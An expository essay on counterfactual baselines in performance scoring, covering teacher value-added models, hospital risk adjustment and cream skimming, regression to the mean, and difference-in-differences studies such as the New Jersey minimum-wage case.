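# Counterfactual baselines, value-added scoring and the manipulation of reference points

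## Scoring an agent against what would otherwise have happened

Counterfactual scoring judges an agent, such as a teacher, a hospital, a company or a piece of software, by the difference it makes rather than by its final results. The score is the observed result minus a baseline, which is an estimate of the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the agent had not acted or had acted differently. Education authorities use these scores for teachers, governments use them to pay for cuts in emissions, and AI safety researchers have built them into penalties for software agents that disturb their surroundings. In every case somebody has to construct the baseline, and sometimes the agent can influence it.

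A small example shows why this is worth the trouble. Two clinics, Hill and Harbour, treat 100 patients each. Hill takes mild cases and Harbour takes severe ones.

| | Hill (mild cases) | Harbour (severe cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recover | 90 | 60 |
| Patients who would have recovered untreated | 85 | 40 |
| Recoveries the clinic added | 5 | 20 |

Hill has 30 more recoveries than Harbour, but Harbour adds 15 more recoveries than Hill to those that would have happened anyway. Ranking by raw results also gives Harbour's manager a reason to turn severe patients away. If Harbour replaces half of its severe patients with mild ones, and treats the mild ones as effectively as Hill does, its total recoveries rise from 60 to 75 while the recoveries it adds fall from 20 to 12.5.

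The Job Training Partnership Act, a US federal programme for disadvantaged workers, scored training centres on raw outcomes. A centre received extra budget when its trainees' average outcomes shortly after training passed a threshold. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, explain why the government settled for this measure. Estimating what trainees would have earned without the programme takes years, is expensive and leads to disputes over method, and managers need feedback sooner. But the measure gives centres an incentive for cream skimming, which means picking the people who will help to meet the short-run goal over those who stand to gain most in the long run.

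The harm from cream skimming depends on who gains most from the service. In the clinic example, mild patients gain least, so skimming wastes treatment, but it helps when the people with the best prospects also gain the most. Heckman and colleagues found that centres responded to the standards, but that the efficiency gains or losses from cream skimming were small. They were more concerned that the outcome measure was weakly and sometimes perversely related to long-run gains. For example, a trainee who goes on to further schooling earns less for a while and more later.

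In *A Formal Model of a Performance Incentive System*, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) describe a training centre that chooses how many people to train, which people, and how much to spend on each. The centre can raise its raw score through better selection or by giving each trainee more help, and the score alone does not show which it did. Subtracting a baseline is an attempt to remove the effect of selection and measure only the effect of the help.

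### Potential outcomes and the score

Statisticians define an agent's effect on a person as Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the person's outcome if the agent serves them and Y(0) is their outcome if it does not. These are called potential outcomes. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gives the example of a fourth-grader who spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one. The child can take the year-end test after only one of them. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and it means that Y(0) can never be observed for anyone the agent served.

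A more basic difficulty is deciding what Y(0) refers to. An effect is always relative to some alternative, and for a pupil that might be a particular other school, an average school or no school at all. Rubin, Stuart and Zanutto (2003) complain in *A Potential Outcomes View of Value-Added Assessment in Education* that the models then used to score schools left this alternative undefined.

The choice of baseline can change the sign of a school's measured effect. Suppose a school's staff raise a pupil's score by 4 points relative to average staff, while the school's neighbourhood and peer group lower it by 6 relative to average surroundings. The school's effect is −2 compared with a typical school, but +4 compared with a school that has identical surroundings and average staff. Raudenbush and Willms (1995), in *The Estimation of School Effects*, argue that parents choosing a school care about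 the first comparison, while officials judging the staff need the second. They also show that the second is much harder to estimate, because good teaching and favourable surroundings tend to occur together and most studies do not measure what the staff do.

Once the alternative is settled, the scorer puts a baseline B in the place of the missing Y(0), and the agent's score is Y − B, where Y is the observed result. For people the agent served, Y is Y(1), so the score splits into two parts:

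Y − B = [Y(1) − Y(0)] + [Y(0) − B]

The left bracket holds the true effect and the right bracket holds the error in the baseline. An agent gains from an increase in either.

A baseline differs from a target, which is a level the agent must reach to earn a reward, like the job-training threshold. A target need not resemble what would have happened anyway. A baseline also differs from the reference point in prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk. That reference point is the level from which a person feels outcomes as gains or losses.

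### Four places to get a baseline

The easiest baseline to obtain is the agent's own past record, such as last year's emissions or a pupil's score in September. According to Holland, the past can stand in for Y(0) only if the untreated outcome does not change with time and the earlier period leaves no lasting effect on the unit. A light switch meets both conditions well enough, which is why flicking it once convinces most people that it works the lamp. Pupils do not meet them because, as Rubin and colleagues point out, they learn and forget even without formal instruction. The gain from September to June therefore equals the school's effect only on the strong assumption that the score would otherwise have stayed the same.

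An evaluator can estimate B from a comparison group of people the agent did not serve, but those people may have had different prospects from the start. Suppose 60 in 100 of Harbour's patients recover, and an evaluator compares them with untreated patients elsewhere, most of them only mildly ill, of whom 70 in 100 recover. Harbour scores −10 and appears to do harm. Its true effect is +20, because only 40 in 100 of its patients would have recovered untreated. The remaining −30 is the difference between the two groups' untreated recovery rates, 40 and 70. Random assignment removes that difference on average. Without it, evaluators rely on an assumption such as parallel trends, under which both groups would have changed by the same amount without treatment.

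Evaluators can also match each treated unit to an untreated one with a similar background. Rubin and colleagues recommend matching before anyone looks at the outcomes, because an evaluator who has seen them can pick the comparison group that gives the desired answer, deliberately or not.

Statistical prediction uses the same kind of information more flexibly. The scorer fits a model to many cases and uses it to predict the result for a person with given characteristics. Value-added models, which score teachers, do this with pupils' earlier test results. These predictions are biased when schools assign pupils to teachers based on factors the model omits. Koedel, Mihaly and Rockoff (2015), in *Value-Added Modeling*, review evidence that assignment is clearly not random even within schools, but they add that the size of the bias depends on how well the recorded characteristics capture the missing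 ones. A model may also have to extrapolate to cases unlike any in its data, such as a school whose pupils resemble none elsewhere, and the resulting baseline can look more precise than it is.

For a software agent, a designer who has a working model of the environment can simulate what happens when the agent does nothing and use the result as B. This removes the need to find comparable people, but the baseline is only as good as the simulation, and the designer also has to define "doing nothing".

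### Regression to the mean

Regression to the mean can make a useless programme look excellent when the baseline is the past record, which is the most popular choice. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, defines it as what happens whenever two paired measurements are imperfectly correlated. A person with an extreme value on one will, on average, have a less extreme value on the other. A very low test score usually reflects some bad luck as well as weak knowledge, and the bad luck tends not to repeat.

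Suppose a test has an average of 50, the same spread each year, and a correlation of 0.6 between one year's scores and the next. A tutor enrols pupils who scored 30, which is 20 points below average. Without tutoring, they would be expected to score 0.6 × 20 = 12 points below average the next year, or 38. A tutor who teaches them nothing can therefore expect a score of +8 if the baseline is last year's score, but zero if the baseline is 38. Value-added models make a similar correction. According to Koedel and colleagues, they typically give a pupil's previous score a weight between 0.6 and 0.8, whereas a simple gain score would give it a weight of 1.

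When two variables have different spreads, the amount of regression toward the mean depends on those spreads as well as on the correlation. *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding*, a reply to the essay, uses the example of parents' and children's heights. With a correlation of 0.5 and a wider spread among the children, the slope is 0.7, so parents 2 inches above average have children about 1.4 inches above average.

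A weakness of the correction is that it depends on which group's mean the scorer uses. Suppose the tutor's pupils all come from a school where the average is 25, and the correlation within that school is also 0.6. They are 5 points above the school average, so their predicted score for next year is 28, a fall of 2 points. Their baseline is therefore 38 or 28, depending on the group in which the scorer places them. *Scientific Misunderstanding*, another reply from 2026, makes this objection using a puzzle that the psychometrician Frederic Lord published in 1967.

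In Lord's puzzle, a university wants to know whether its canteen diet affects men and women differently. The average weight of each sex is the same in June as in September. One statistician takes each student's September weight as the baseline, sees no average change in either sex, and concludes that the diet affected both equally. Another compares men and women who started at the same weight, finds the men heavier in June, and concludes that the diet made men gain more. As Rubin and colleagues recount, either can be right, because each assumes something different about what the students would have weighed on another diet. Every student ate the canteen food, so neither these data nor more of the same kind can show which assumption is correct.

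The problem is acute when people are selected at an extreme moment. Researchers used random assignment to test a programme in Camden, New Jersey, in which nurses and social workers visited patients with repeated hospital stays. Patients in the programme were 38 percentage points less likely to have a hospital stay in the six months after enrolment than in the six months before. Admissions fell similarly in the control group. Within 180 days of discharge, 62.3 percent of patients in the programme were readmitted, compared with 61.7 percent of the control group. Against an older baseline, the period from 12 to 18 months before enrolment, the same programme seemed to have made a hospital stay 29 percentage points more likely.

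The programme may still have helped some people. *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* (Yang, Wiest and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the trial's 782 participants and found lower readmission rates at 30 and 90 days among those who took part more fully. But these patients might have done better even without the programme, so the comparison needs a baseline for them.

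### Wrong baselines and manipulable baselines

All the errors so far are estimation errors, in which the baseline B does not equal the counterfactual outcome Y(0). A different problem arises when the agent's own choices affect B. This problem needs different remedies, and improving the accuracy of B may do nothing to prevent manipulation.

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began to publish death rates for heart bypass operations, adjusted for how ill each hospital's patients were. This adjustment in effect sets a baseline of expected deaths. Rubin and colleagues cite a study which found that the reported incidence of risk factors such as congestive heart failure rose after individual physicians began to receive such scores. Recording more risk factors raises the number of expected deaths, which improves the surgeon's score. Rubin and colleagues presume that this was the motive,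 but more thorough record-keeping could produce the same rise.

Even with honest records, surgeons can also benefit from choosing their patients. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) notes that a doctor at the bedside can see things that the adjustment formula omits. A surgeon who accepts patients healthier than their records suggest gets a baseline that overestimates deaths. The paper compared the two states with the rest of the country, measuring illness by hospital use in the previous year. On that measure, bypass patients became roughly 3.5 to 7 percent healthier relative to heart-attack patients, whom hospitals can hardly select because they arrive as emergencies.

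Publication helped by moving sicker patients towards teaching hospitals. But among heart-attack patients who had also been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, on a base of 9.4 percent. The estimate assumes that the two states would otherwise have followed the same course as the others, and it held up when the researchers compared them only with neighbouring states.

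In both cases the agent gains from the baseline's error, the right-hand bracket. Even a perfectly accurate baseline does not solve the problem, because the agent can change the counterfactual itself by acting before scoring starts. Suppose scoring at Harbour starts in June, and the scorer knows exactly how many patients would recover from then on without treatment. In the spring, Harbour could offer cheap early care. If it does, 70 of its 100 patients would recover with no further help and 80 recover with treatment, for a score of 10. If it skips the early care, 40 would recover without treatment and 60 recover with it, as in the table, for a score of 20. Skipping early care means 20 fewer patients recover, yet the score doubles. B equals Y(0) in both cases, so the higher score does not come from an error in the baseline.

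The reverse combination, a wrong baseline that the agent can't influence, is often less harmful than it looks. Suppose the scorer fixes Harbour's list of patients in advance and sets the baseline at 55, when the correct figure is 40. With 60 recoveries, Harbour scores 5 instead of the 20 it deserves. But Harbour can't change the baseline, and each additional recovery still raises its score by one, as it would under the correct baseline, so it has the same reason to treat patients well.

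The error spoils any use of the score's level. Harbour now ties with Hill, even though Hill adds only a quarter as many recoveries, and if funding follows the ranking, Harbour loses money it has earned. Adding a target makes matters worse. If Harbour receives a bonus only for scores above 15, it needs 71 recoveries to qualify. If it can't reach that number, the extra effort that would have saved a few more patients earns it nothing.

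## How value-added models predict a pupil's score, and how accurate they are

A value-added model predicts a baseline for each pupil in a teacher's class, which is roughly the score the pupil would get with an average teacher. The teacher's value-added score is the average of the pupils' actual scores minus their predicted scores, adjusted for luck. Most of the debate about accuracy is about what the predictions leave out.

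### From pupils' results to a teacher's score

Analysts begin by fitting a regression to the results of thousands of pupils. Koedel and colleagues give the usual form, which in words is:

this year's score = constant + b₁ × last year's score + b₂ × pupil characteristics + b₃ × class and school characteristics + residual

The pupil characteristics usually include gender, race, eligibility for free lunches, English proficiency and special-education status. The class characteristics are mostly averages of these among classmates. Last year's score matters most, because it reflects everything that had shaped the pupil by then, including family and earlier teachers. The residual is the pupil's actual score minus the predicted one.

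Next, the analysts average the residuals of each teacher's pupils. Suppose a class has 25 pupils, and the model uses only last year's score. In *Student Sorting and Bias in Value-Added Estimation*, the economist Jesse Rothstein (2009) found that among North Carolina pupils at the same school, each extra point in fourth-grade reading predicted 0.68 of a point in fifth grade, so 0.68 is a realistic weight for last year's score. In the table, each row stands for five pupils with identical results. Scores are in standard deviations, and zero is the average.

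| Last year's score | Predicted score | Actual score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| −0.50 | −0.34 | −0.10 | 0.24 |
| −1.50 | −1.02 | −0.89 | 0.13 |

The average residual is 0.20, so the class finished a fifth of a standard deviation above its baseline. Some of that is probably luck. A few pupils may have guessed well, or a dog may have barked outside another school on test day. The last step therefore shrinks the average toward zero, the score of an average teacher:

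value-added score = r × average residual, where r = variance of lasting teacher differences ÷ (variance of lasting teacher differences + variance of noise)

The fraction r is the reliability of the average. *An Evaluation of Bias in Three Measures of Teacher Quality* (Bacher-Hicks, Chin and colleagues, 2017), which reports an experiment described below, provides figures for mathematics. Among its teachers, yearly class averages had a standard deviation of 0.262. The lasting part, estimated from how closely one year's averages tracked the next year's, had a standard deviation of 0.198. So r is 0.198² ÷ 0.262², or 0.57, and the teacher's score is 0.57 × 0.20 = 0.11. If the teacher averaged 0.20 over two years with independent noise, r would rise to 0.73 and the score to 0.15.

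Shrinkage makes scores less erratic, but it pulls the score of an excellent teacher with few pupils too close to the average. Scores still vary considerably from year to year. Koedel and colleagues report correlations between one year's score and the next of 0.47 to 0.64 for models like this one, and of only 0.18 to 0.33 for models that compare teachers solely within schools. They point out that performance figures for salespeople and baseball players are similarly unstable. They also argue that a district deciding which teachers to keep should care how well a score predicts performance over a whole career, and that scores correlate more strongly with career performance than with the next year's score.

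The baseline can also depend on how the regression weights are estimated. If better teachers tend to teach richer pupils, a regression that ignores who taught whom will attribute some of the teachers' effect to the pupils' wealth and set the baseline for those classes too high. Analysts can avoid this by estimating the weights from differences between pupils of the same teacher, although Koedel and colleagues warn that this can correct too little for pupils' circumstances. The choice hardly matters in North Carolina, where *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers* (Rothstein, 2017) found that the two methods produced class averages with a correlation of 0.98.

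A more serious problem remains after shrinkage. Rothstein splits a class's average residual into four parts:

average residual = teacher's true effect + lasting bias + one-year bias + noise

The bias terms come from sorting, the non-random assignment of pupils to teachers. If a school gives a teacher an unusually promising class once, the bias lasts one year, and shrinkage treats it as noise. But a school may send hyperactive children to the same teacher every year because it believes she is good with them. If the model has no measure of hyperactivity, her pupils will score below their predictions every year, and more years of data will make analysts more confident in the wrong score.

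### Fifth-grade teachers and fourth-grade gains

A fifth-grade teacher cannot change what her pupils learned in fourth grade. Rothstein (2008), in *Teacher Quality in Educational Production*, used this fact to test value-added models. He first estimated fifth-grade teachers' effects in the usual way, using the records of about 60,000 North Carolina pupils who were in fifth grade in 2000–01. Then he ran the same model with the pupils' fourth-grade gains as the outcome. If schools had assigned pupils to fifth-grade classes at random, the teachers should have shown no effect on those gains.

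Fifth-grade teachers appeared to have a large effect on their pupils' fourth-grade gains. The standard deviation of these apparent effects was 0.08 in both mathematics and reading, compared with 0.15 in mathematics and 0.11 in reading for their effects on fifth-grade gains. Schools were evidently assigning pupils to teachers in ways that were related to the pupils' earlier progress. Rothstein gives ordinary reasons for this. Principals group children by ability, separate those who cause trouble together, and give easy classes to teachers they want to keep. Parents also ask for particular teachers.

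Such sorting distorts scores because gains tend to reverse, another case of regression to the mean. According to Rothstein, a pupil whose fourth-grade gain was one standard deviation above average will typically have a fifth-grade gain about 0.4 standard deviations below average. In a model of simple gains, a teacher therefore scores too low if the pupils made large gains the year before, and gets credit for their recovery if they made small ones.

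Controlling for last year's score removes only part of the problem. Two pupils can finish fourth grade with the same score after starting from different third-grade scores, and the one who started higher will, on average, do better in fifth grade. A model that controls only for the fourth-grade score doesn't account for this difference. When Rothstein compared pupils with equal fourth-grade scores, their fifth-grade classes still predicted their fourth-grade gains. The pattern was stronger in reading than in mathematics, where it was no longer statistically significant once he also controlled for the fourth-grade teacher.

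The falsification test detects sorting better than it measures bias. If schools sort pupils only on information in the records, analysts can add that information to the model, and Rothstein's 2009 paper found that some feasible models would then be nearly free of bias. If principals also use what they have seen in the classroom, even the best model may be substantially biased, and the test doesn't measure how much of this sorting occurs. Koedel and colleagues cite work by Goldhaber and Chaplin showing that the test can reject a model whose teacher scores are unbiased. They also relay a report that Rothstein agreed, in correspondence, that failing the test is neither necessary nor sufficient for bias.

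### Random assignment

A more direct check is to calculate teachers' scores in ordinary years, assign their next classes at random, and see whether the scores predict the classes' results. Suppose two teachers' scores differ by 0.10. If their new classes' results also differ by 0.10 on average, the forecast is correct. If the results differ by only 0.085, the slope of results on scores is 0.85 and the forecast bias is 1 − 0.85, or 15 percent.

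Thomas Kane and Douglas Staiger ran the first of three such experiments, in Los Angeles. The Measures of Effective Teaching project, funded by the Gates Foundation, ran a much larger one, and Bacher-Hicks and colleagues ran the third. The table shows the slopes, where 1 means no forecast bias.

| Experiment | Size | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kane and Staiger (2008) | 156 classrooms | 0.85 | 0.99 |
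| Measures of Effective Teaching (2013) | over 1,100 teachers in six districts | 1.04 | 0.70 |
| Bacher-Hicks and colleagues | 66 teachers in four districts | 0.85 | not tested |

None of these slopes differs significantly from 1, but the estimates are imprecise. In the third experiment, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.40 to 1.29. Pooling the mathematics results of all three gives a slope of 0.946 with a standard error of 0.098, so the interval runs from about 0.75 to 1.14. The experiments clearly rule out the idea that the scores reflect only which pupils a teacher happens to get, but they cannot distinguish a forecast bias of zero from one of 15 or 20 percent.

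In all of these experiments, some pupils did not stay with the teacher they were assigned. In the Measures of Effective Teaching project, between 27 and 66 percent stayed, depending on the district. Bacher-Hicks and colleagues had higher compliance. They randomly assigned class lists within groups of two or three teachers in the same grade and school, and 71 percent of the 1,177 pupils stayed with their assigned teacher all year. Because the others may have moved for reasons related to how well they were likely to do, the researchers used only the differences in teacher quality that came from the random assignment.

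The draw also included only teachers whose principals thought they could take any of the classes. This left out most specialists, such as special-education teachers, for whom lasting bias is most plausible. Because each draw was within a single school, the experiments provide little evidence about comparisons between schools. The two later experiments also based their predictions on several measures, including classroom observations and pupil surveys, although past value-added counted most.

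### Teachers who change schools

In a 2014 study of New York City, Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff used far more data by looking at what happens when teachers arrive, leave or change grades. Suppose a school has three fourth-grade classes of equal size, and a teacher with a score of 0.15 is replaced by one with a score of zero. The average score of the grade's teachers falls by 0.05, so the next group of fourth-graders should do 0.05 worse than the last if the scores are right. Because the comparison covers the whole grade, it doesn't matter which teacher gets which pupils within it. The researchers calculated each teacher's score from other years, so that luck in the years they were comparing could not affect both the predicted change and the actual one.

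The slope was 0.957, with a standard error of 0.034, so forecast bias was about 4 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In a separate check, the team linked pupils to their parents' tax records, which cover income, marriage, home ownership and retirement saving that no school model includes. Leaving out this information biased the scores by only about 0.2 percent, according to Koedel and colleagues. Rothstein replied that principals do not see tax returns, and that fixed family traits are unlikely to capture sorting on a child's recent progress.

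Rothstein repeated the teacher-switching analysis in North Carolina and found almost the same slope, 1.030. He then applied the logic of his earlier test. Changes in this year's teaching staff should not predict the incoming pupils' scores from the year before, but they did, with a slope of 0.144. Grades that gained teachers with higher value-added scores were also gaining better-prepared pupils. When he adjusted for this in various ways, the slope on current results never exceeded 0.93, and his preferred estimates were around 0.85.

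He traced much of the problem to missing classrooms. Teachers who appear in the data for only a year or two have no score from other years, so the original study dropped them and their pupils. In New York this affected 16 percent of teacher observations. Comparing whole grades cancels out the sorting within them only if every classroom is included. Giving the missing teachers the average score, zero, and returning their pupils to the sample produces a slope of 0.877 in New York and 0.936 in North Carolina.

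Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017) reject both points in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, a reply to Rothstein's comment of the same title. They argue that teachers in the same grade and school tend to have similar scores, so zero is a poor guess for a missing score, and the error flattens the slope even when there is no bias. In schools with no missing data, they find no sign of forecast bias in New York, North Carolina or Los Angeles, where a third team had repeated the study. Rothstein considers those estimates imprecise, but Chetty and colleagues think their standard errors, about 4 percentage points, are small enough.

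Chetty and colleagues argue that the test using pupils' earlier scores compares data with itself. Some teachers who join a grade taught the same children the year before, and a good year for those children raises both their earlier scores and the teacher's estimated value-added. Leaving out these teachers cut the slope on earlier scores in New York from 0.171 to a statistically insignificant 0.052 and barely changed the estimate of forecast bias. This is a good answer to much of what Rothstein found, but not all of it, because in North Carolina he found a similar association using only characteristics such as race and free-lunch status, which no teacher's past results can have influenced. Chetty and colleagues call that correlation small and report that it does not appear in New York.

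The two sides disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Chetty and colleagues calculate that every estimate in the three districts and states implies that at least 86 percent of the difference between teachers' scores reflects a difference in their effects on test results. Rothstein's preferred figure is 85 percent. Either figure implies that a district would raise test results by replacing low-scoring teachers with high-scoring ones.

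### Accurate on average, wrong for individuals

A teacher whose job depends on the score needs a different kind of accuracy. Scores can forecast perfectly on average and still misjudge every teacher, as in this invented example:

| Teacher | True effect | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ames | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Boyd | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Cole | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| Diaz | −0.20 | −0.10 |

The two teachers who score 0.10 have true effects that average 0.10, and the two who score −0.10 have true effects that average −0.10, so forecast bias is zero. But Boyd scores the same as Ames, who is much better, and higher than Cole, who is as good as Boyd. This can happen when schools tend to give their best teachers pupils who are harder to teach than their records suggest.

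Rothstein estimates how large these individual errors are. If the errors are unrelated to teachers' true effects, their variance as a share of the variance of true effects is 1/λ − 1, where λ is the slope. A slope of 0.85 gives about 18 percent, and he puts the plausible range at 10 to 20 percent. One study of North Carolina estimated a correlation of −0.3 between errors and true effects, which raises his figure to nearly 35 percent. He therefore summarizes the variance of the bias as perhaps 10 to 35 percent of the variance of true effects, which is about 32 to 59 percent in standard deviations. If true effects had a standard deviation of 0.15, the errors from sorting would have a standard deviation of roughly 0.05 to 0.09.

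The range depends heavily on that correlation, which cannot be estimated from the teacher-switching data. Rothstein acknowledges that without an assumption about it, the share could be anywhere from 4 to 100 percent. Chetty and colleagues object to deriving individual errors from forecast bias and want new experiments to measure them directly. But they concede that individual errors could exceed Rothstein's estimate even if forecast bias is smaller than they estimated. So the evidence supports using the scores to predict the average effect of a change of staff, but it does not show that an individual teacher's score is fair.

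All of these tests also use the end-of-year exam as the outcome that matters. Rothstein found in his 2008 data that a teacher's first-year effect had a correlation of only 0.33 to 0.51 with her cumulative effect after two years. Chetty and colleagues found that pupils of teachers with high value-added scores later earned more and were more likely to attend college. Rothstein's estimates of these long-run effects were much smaller when he added controls, and none of his estimates from the teacher-switching design differed significantly from zero. Chetty and colleagues reply that his sample is too small to rule out effects as large as theirs.

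### Pupils who move

The validation studies provide little evidence about whole schools whose pupils differ from those elsewhere. Ohio scores its schools with the Education Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), a commercial model that predicts each pupil's result from earlier test scores. Kingsbury (2026), in *The Mobility Penalty in School Value-added Accountability*, compared the scores of 3,005 Ohio schools for 2024–25 with the percentage of pupils who entered or left each school during the year.

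Schools where more pupils came or went scored lower, by 0.0039 for each additional percentage point. The association held under every set of controls, with estimates between 0.0023 and 0.0052. Schools where at least a quarter of pupils came or went scored 0.108 lower than the rest, or 0.047 lower with the fullest controls. This gap matters in practice because a score of −0.20 or below qualifies a school for one star out of five on the growth part of its report card. Scores were that low at 32.2 percent of the high-mobility schools and 7.3 percent of the others.

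Kingsbury reads this as a sign that the model penalises schools for disruption they did not cause. That may be right, because if moving house sets a child back and the model doesn't account for the move, the child's baseline is too high. But the same pattern would appear if schools with high pupil turnover taught less well, perhaps because they also struggle to keep staff, or if poor teaching drove families away. Kingsbury thinks the last explanation unlikely, since research on school choice finds that parents respond more to a school's raw results than to its value-added score.

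School averages from a single year cannot separate these explanations, or show whether the shortfall is among the pupils who moved or among their classmates. The controls don't fully solve this, because adding race cuts the sample almost in half, to 1,533 schools, and some of the other controls, such as attendance, may themselves be results of mobility. Kingsbury also applies the 25 percent threshold to everyone who entered or left, whereas Ohio law applies it to pupils who have been at the school for less than a year. The study is good evidence that high-mobility schools get low scores, but it doesn't bear directly on teachers' scores. Finding out how much of the gap is error in the baseline would require following individual pupils from school to school.

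### Where American states use the scores

Value-added scores spread quickly through American teacher evaluation, then became somewhat less common. According to Education Week (2019), 15 states required evaluations to include data on pupils' growth in 2009, 43 did in 2015 and 34 in 2019. The National Council on Teacher Quality (NCTQ), a Washington group that favours measuring teachers by test results, compiled those figures. A later NCTQ list, *Do states require student growth data to be included in teacher evaluations?*, includes 30 states, and its notes refer to the 2021–22 and 2022–23 school years. NCTQ's summary page, *Teacher Evaluation*, lists 21 states without the requirement, which leaves 29.

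These numbers are only a rough guide to the use of value-added models. "Growth data" also covers simpler measures, and *Student Growth Models* (Mills, 2025) finds that methods vary widely across the 50 states, with some used to evaluate teachers and others to rate schools or direct help to pupils. North Carolina, for example, uses EVAAS to hold schools accountable but is not on the NCTQ list for teachers. Sources also disagree about individual states. NCTQ lists Texas among those with a requirement, while the Tennessee Department of Education's *Teacher Evaluation Report* (2026) describes growth data there as optional.

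Tennessee, where the EVAAS method originated, still attaches serious consequences to the scores. In 2024–25, growth made up 35 percent of the evaluation for teachers with an individual growth score, which in most tested subjects is a value-added score. If a teacher reaches one of the top two of five value-added levels, her district may also let her use that level as her entire evaluation, if it helps her. To earn tenure, a teacher normally needs one of the top two overall ratings in each of the last two years of a five-year probation. Twenty-three districts used the overall rating to decide who received a bonus.

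### When pay depends on the score

Forecast bias depends on how schools assign pupils as well as on the formula, and payment can change those assignments. A principal might know of five pupils who will beat their predictions by 0.30 whoever teaches them, because family crises that have since passed lowered their scores last year. If the principal puts them in the worked example's class of 25, in place of five pupils who would exactly match their predictions with an average teacher, the average residual rises by 5 × 0.30 ÷ 25, or 0.06, even though the teaching is no better. That increase is almost a third of the standard deviation of lasting teacher differences in the 2017 experiment.

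Nobody has a reason to make this swap to raise a score when nothing depends on the score. An experiment that uses scores from such years measures the bias that ordinary sorting produces, and its result may not hold once the scores matter to teachers and principals. In 2008 Rothstein predicted that under high stakes, teachers would lobby for pupils likely to yield high scores, and principals would steer those pupils toward favoured staff. Koedel and colleagues judge the existing scores to be largely unbiased, but they also warn that using them in evaluations could change how pupils are sorted. Bacher-Hicks and colleagues end their paper with a similar warning.

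Repeating the experiments in a system that pays by results would show whether sorting had become worse, but it would not detect every change in behaviour. A teacher who spends the spring drilling likely exam questions will raise scores even in a randomly assigned class. The experiment would still support her value-added score, because she did cause the higher marks, even if her pupils had forgotten most of the material a year later.

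## Difference-in-differences and the comparison group's trend

Value-added models rely on records of thousands of similar pupils. An evaluator of a new law or a town's job scheme has far fewer cases to compare, and those cases may differ from the treated one in ways that no record captures. With difference-in-differences, the evaluator uses only the comparison group's change over time and ignores its level.

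### The estimator and its assumption

Suppose Northtown's job centre starts a coaching scheme and Southtown's does not. Each town has 1,000 jobseekers a year, and the table shows how many found work.

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northtown (scheme) | 400 | 480 | +80 |
| Southtown (no scheme) | 500 | 530 | +30 |

The evaluator assumes that Northtown would also have gained 30 without the scheme. That puts the baseline at 430 and the score at 480 − 430 = 50, which is the difference between the two towns' gains, 80 − 30. Permanent differences between the towns, such as better buses in Southtown, cancel out because they affect both years equally.

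In the notation of potential outcomes, let Y₁ be a result in the year before and Y₂ a result in the year after, with (1) for treated and (0) for untreated. Adding and subtracting the treated group's missing untreated result, Y₂(0), splits the estimate in two:

estimate = E[Y₂(1) − Y₂(0) | treated] + {E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | treated] − E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | comparison]}

The term before the braces is the average effect on the treated group. The braces hold the baseline's error, which is the gap between the two groups' untreated trends. Parallel trends is the assumption that this gap is zero:

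E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | treated] = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | comparison]

If Northtown would have reached 430 without the scheme, the assumption holds and the scheme found work for 50 people. But if a large Northtown employer had frozen hiring the year before, and the end of the freeze would have raised the figure to 470 anyway, the true effect would be 10. The evaluator would still report 50, because the four averages are the same in both cases.

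The assumption also depends on the unit of measurement. Southtown's gain of 30 is 6 percent, and a 6 percent gain in Northtown would give a baseline of 424 and a score of 56. Alberto Abadie, Joshua Angrist and two co-authors point out in *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence* (2025) that groups whose trends are parallel in logarithms have diverging trends in levels, and that researchers rarely have a clear reason to prefer either.

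### New Jersey's minimum wage

The best-known application is David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 study of fast-food restaurants. New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in April 1992, while neighbouring Pennsylvania stayed at $4.25. Card and Krueger surveyed restaurants on both sides of the border before and after the increase and counted staff in full-time equivalents.

| Average staff per restaurant | Before | After | Change |
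|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 20.44 | 21.03 | +0.59 |
| Pennsylvania | 23.33 | 21.17 | −2.16 |

The estimate is 0.59 + 2.16 = 2.75 extra staff per restaurant, whereas a simple model of the labour market predicts a loss. Almost four-fifths of the estimate comes from the fall in Pennsylvania, so the result depends on whether New Jersey's restaurants would have lost staff in the same way if the minimum wage had stayed the same.

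Much of the later dispute was about data. For *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment*, David Neumark and William Wascher collected payroll records from 230 restaurants and concluded that employment had fallen in New Jersey relative to Pennsylvania. They also found that the standard deviation of employment changes was three times as large in the telephone survey as in the payroll data, which suggests that the survey answers were noisy. In *A Reanalysis of the Effect of the New Jersey Minimum Wage Increase*, Card and Krueger (1998) traced the disagreement to a few restaurants in Pennsylvania, where the law did not apply. These restaurants belonged to a single franchisee, who had supplied the original Pennsylvania payroll data. Once Card and Krueger allowed for how often restaurants reported their payrolls, they found that hours had grown equally in the two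 states.

### Ashenfelter's dip

In 1978 the economist Orley Ashenfelter noticed that people's earnings tend to fall shortly before they enter a training programme. Many enrol because they have just lost a job or some of their hours. Suppose a worker who usually earns $1,000 a month is down to $600 on joining and would return to $1,000 within months without any help. If the comparison group earns a steady $1,000, a useless course appears to raise pay by $400, because difference-in-differences removes permanent gaps between groups but not temporary ones.

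Smith (1996), in *Three Essays on the Economics of Evaluating Social Programs*, followed the control group from the randomised experiment on the Job Training Partnership Act, the federal programme that scored its centres on raw outcomes. Members of this group had applied for training and been turned away by lot. Within six months, their average earnings returned to the level before the dip, and among women and young people they then rose above it.

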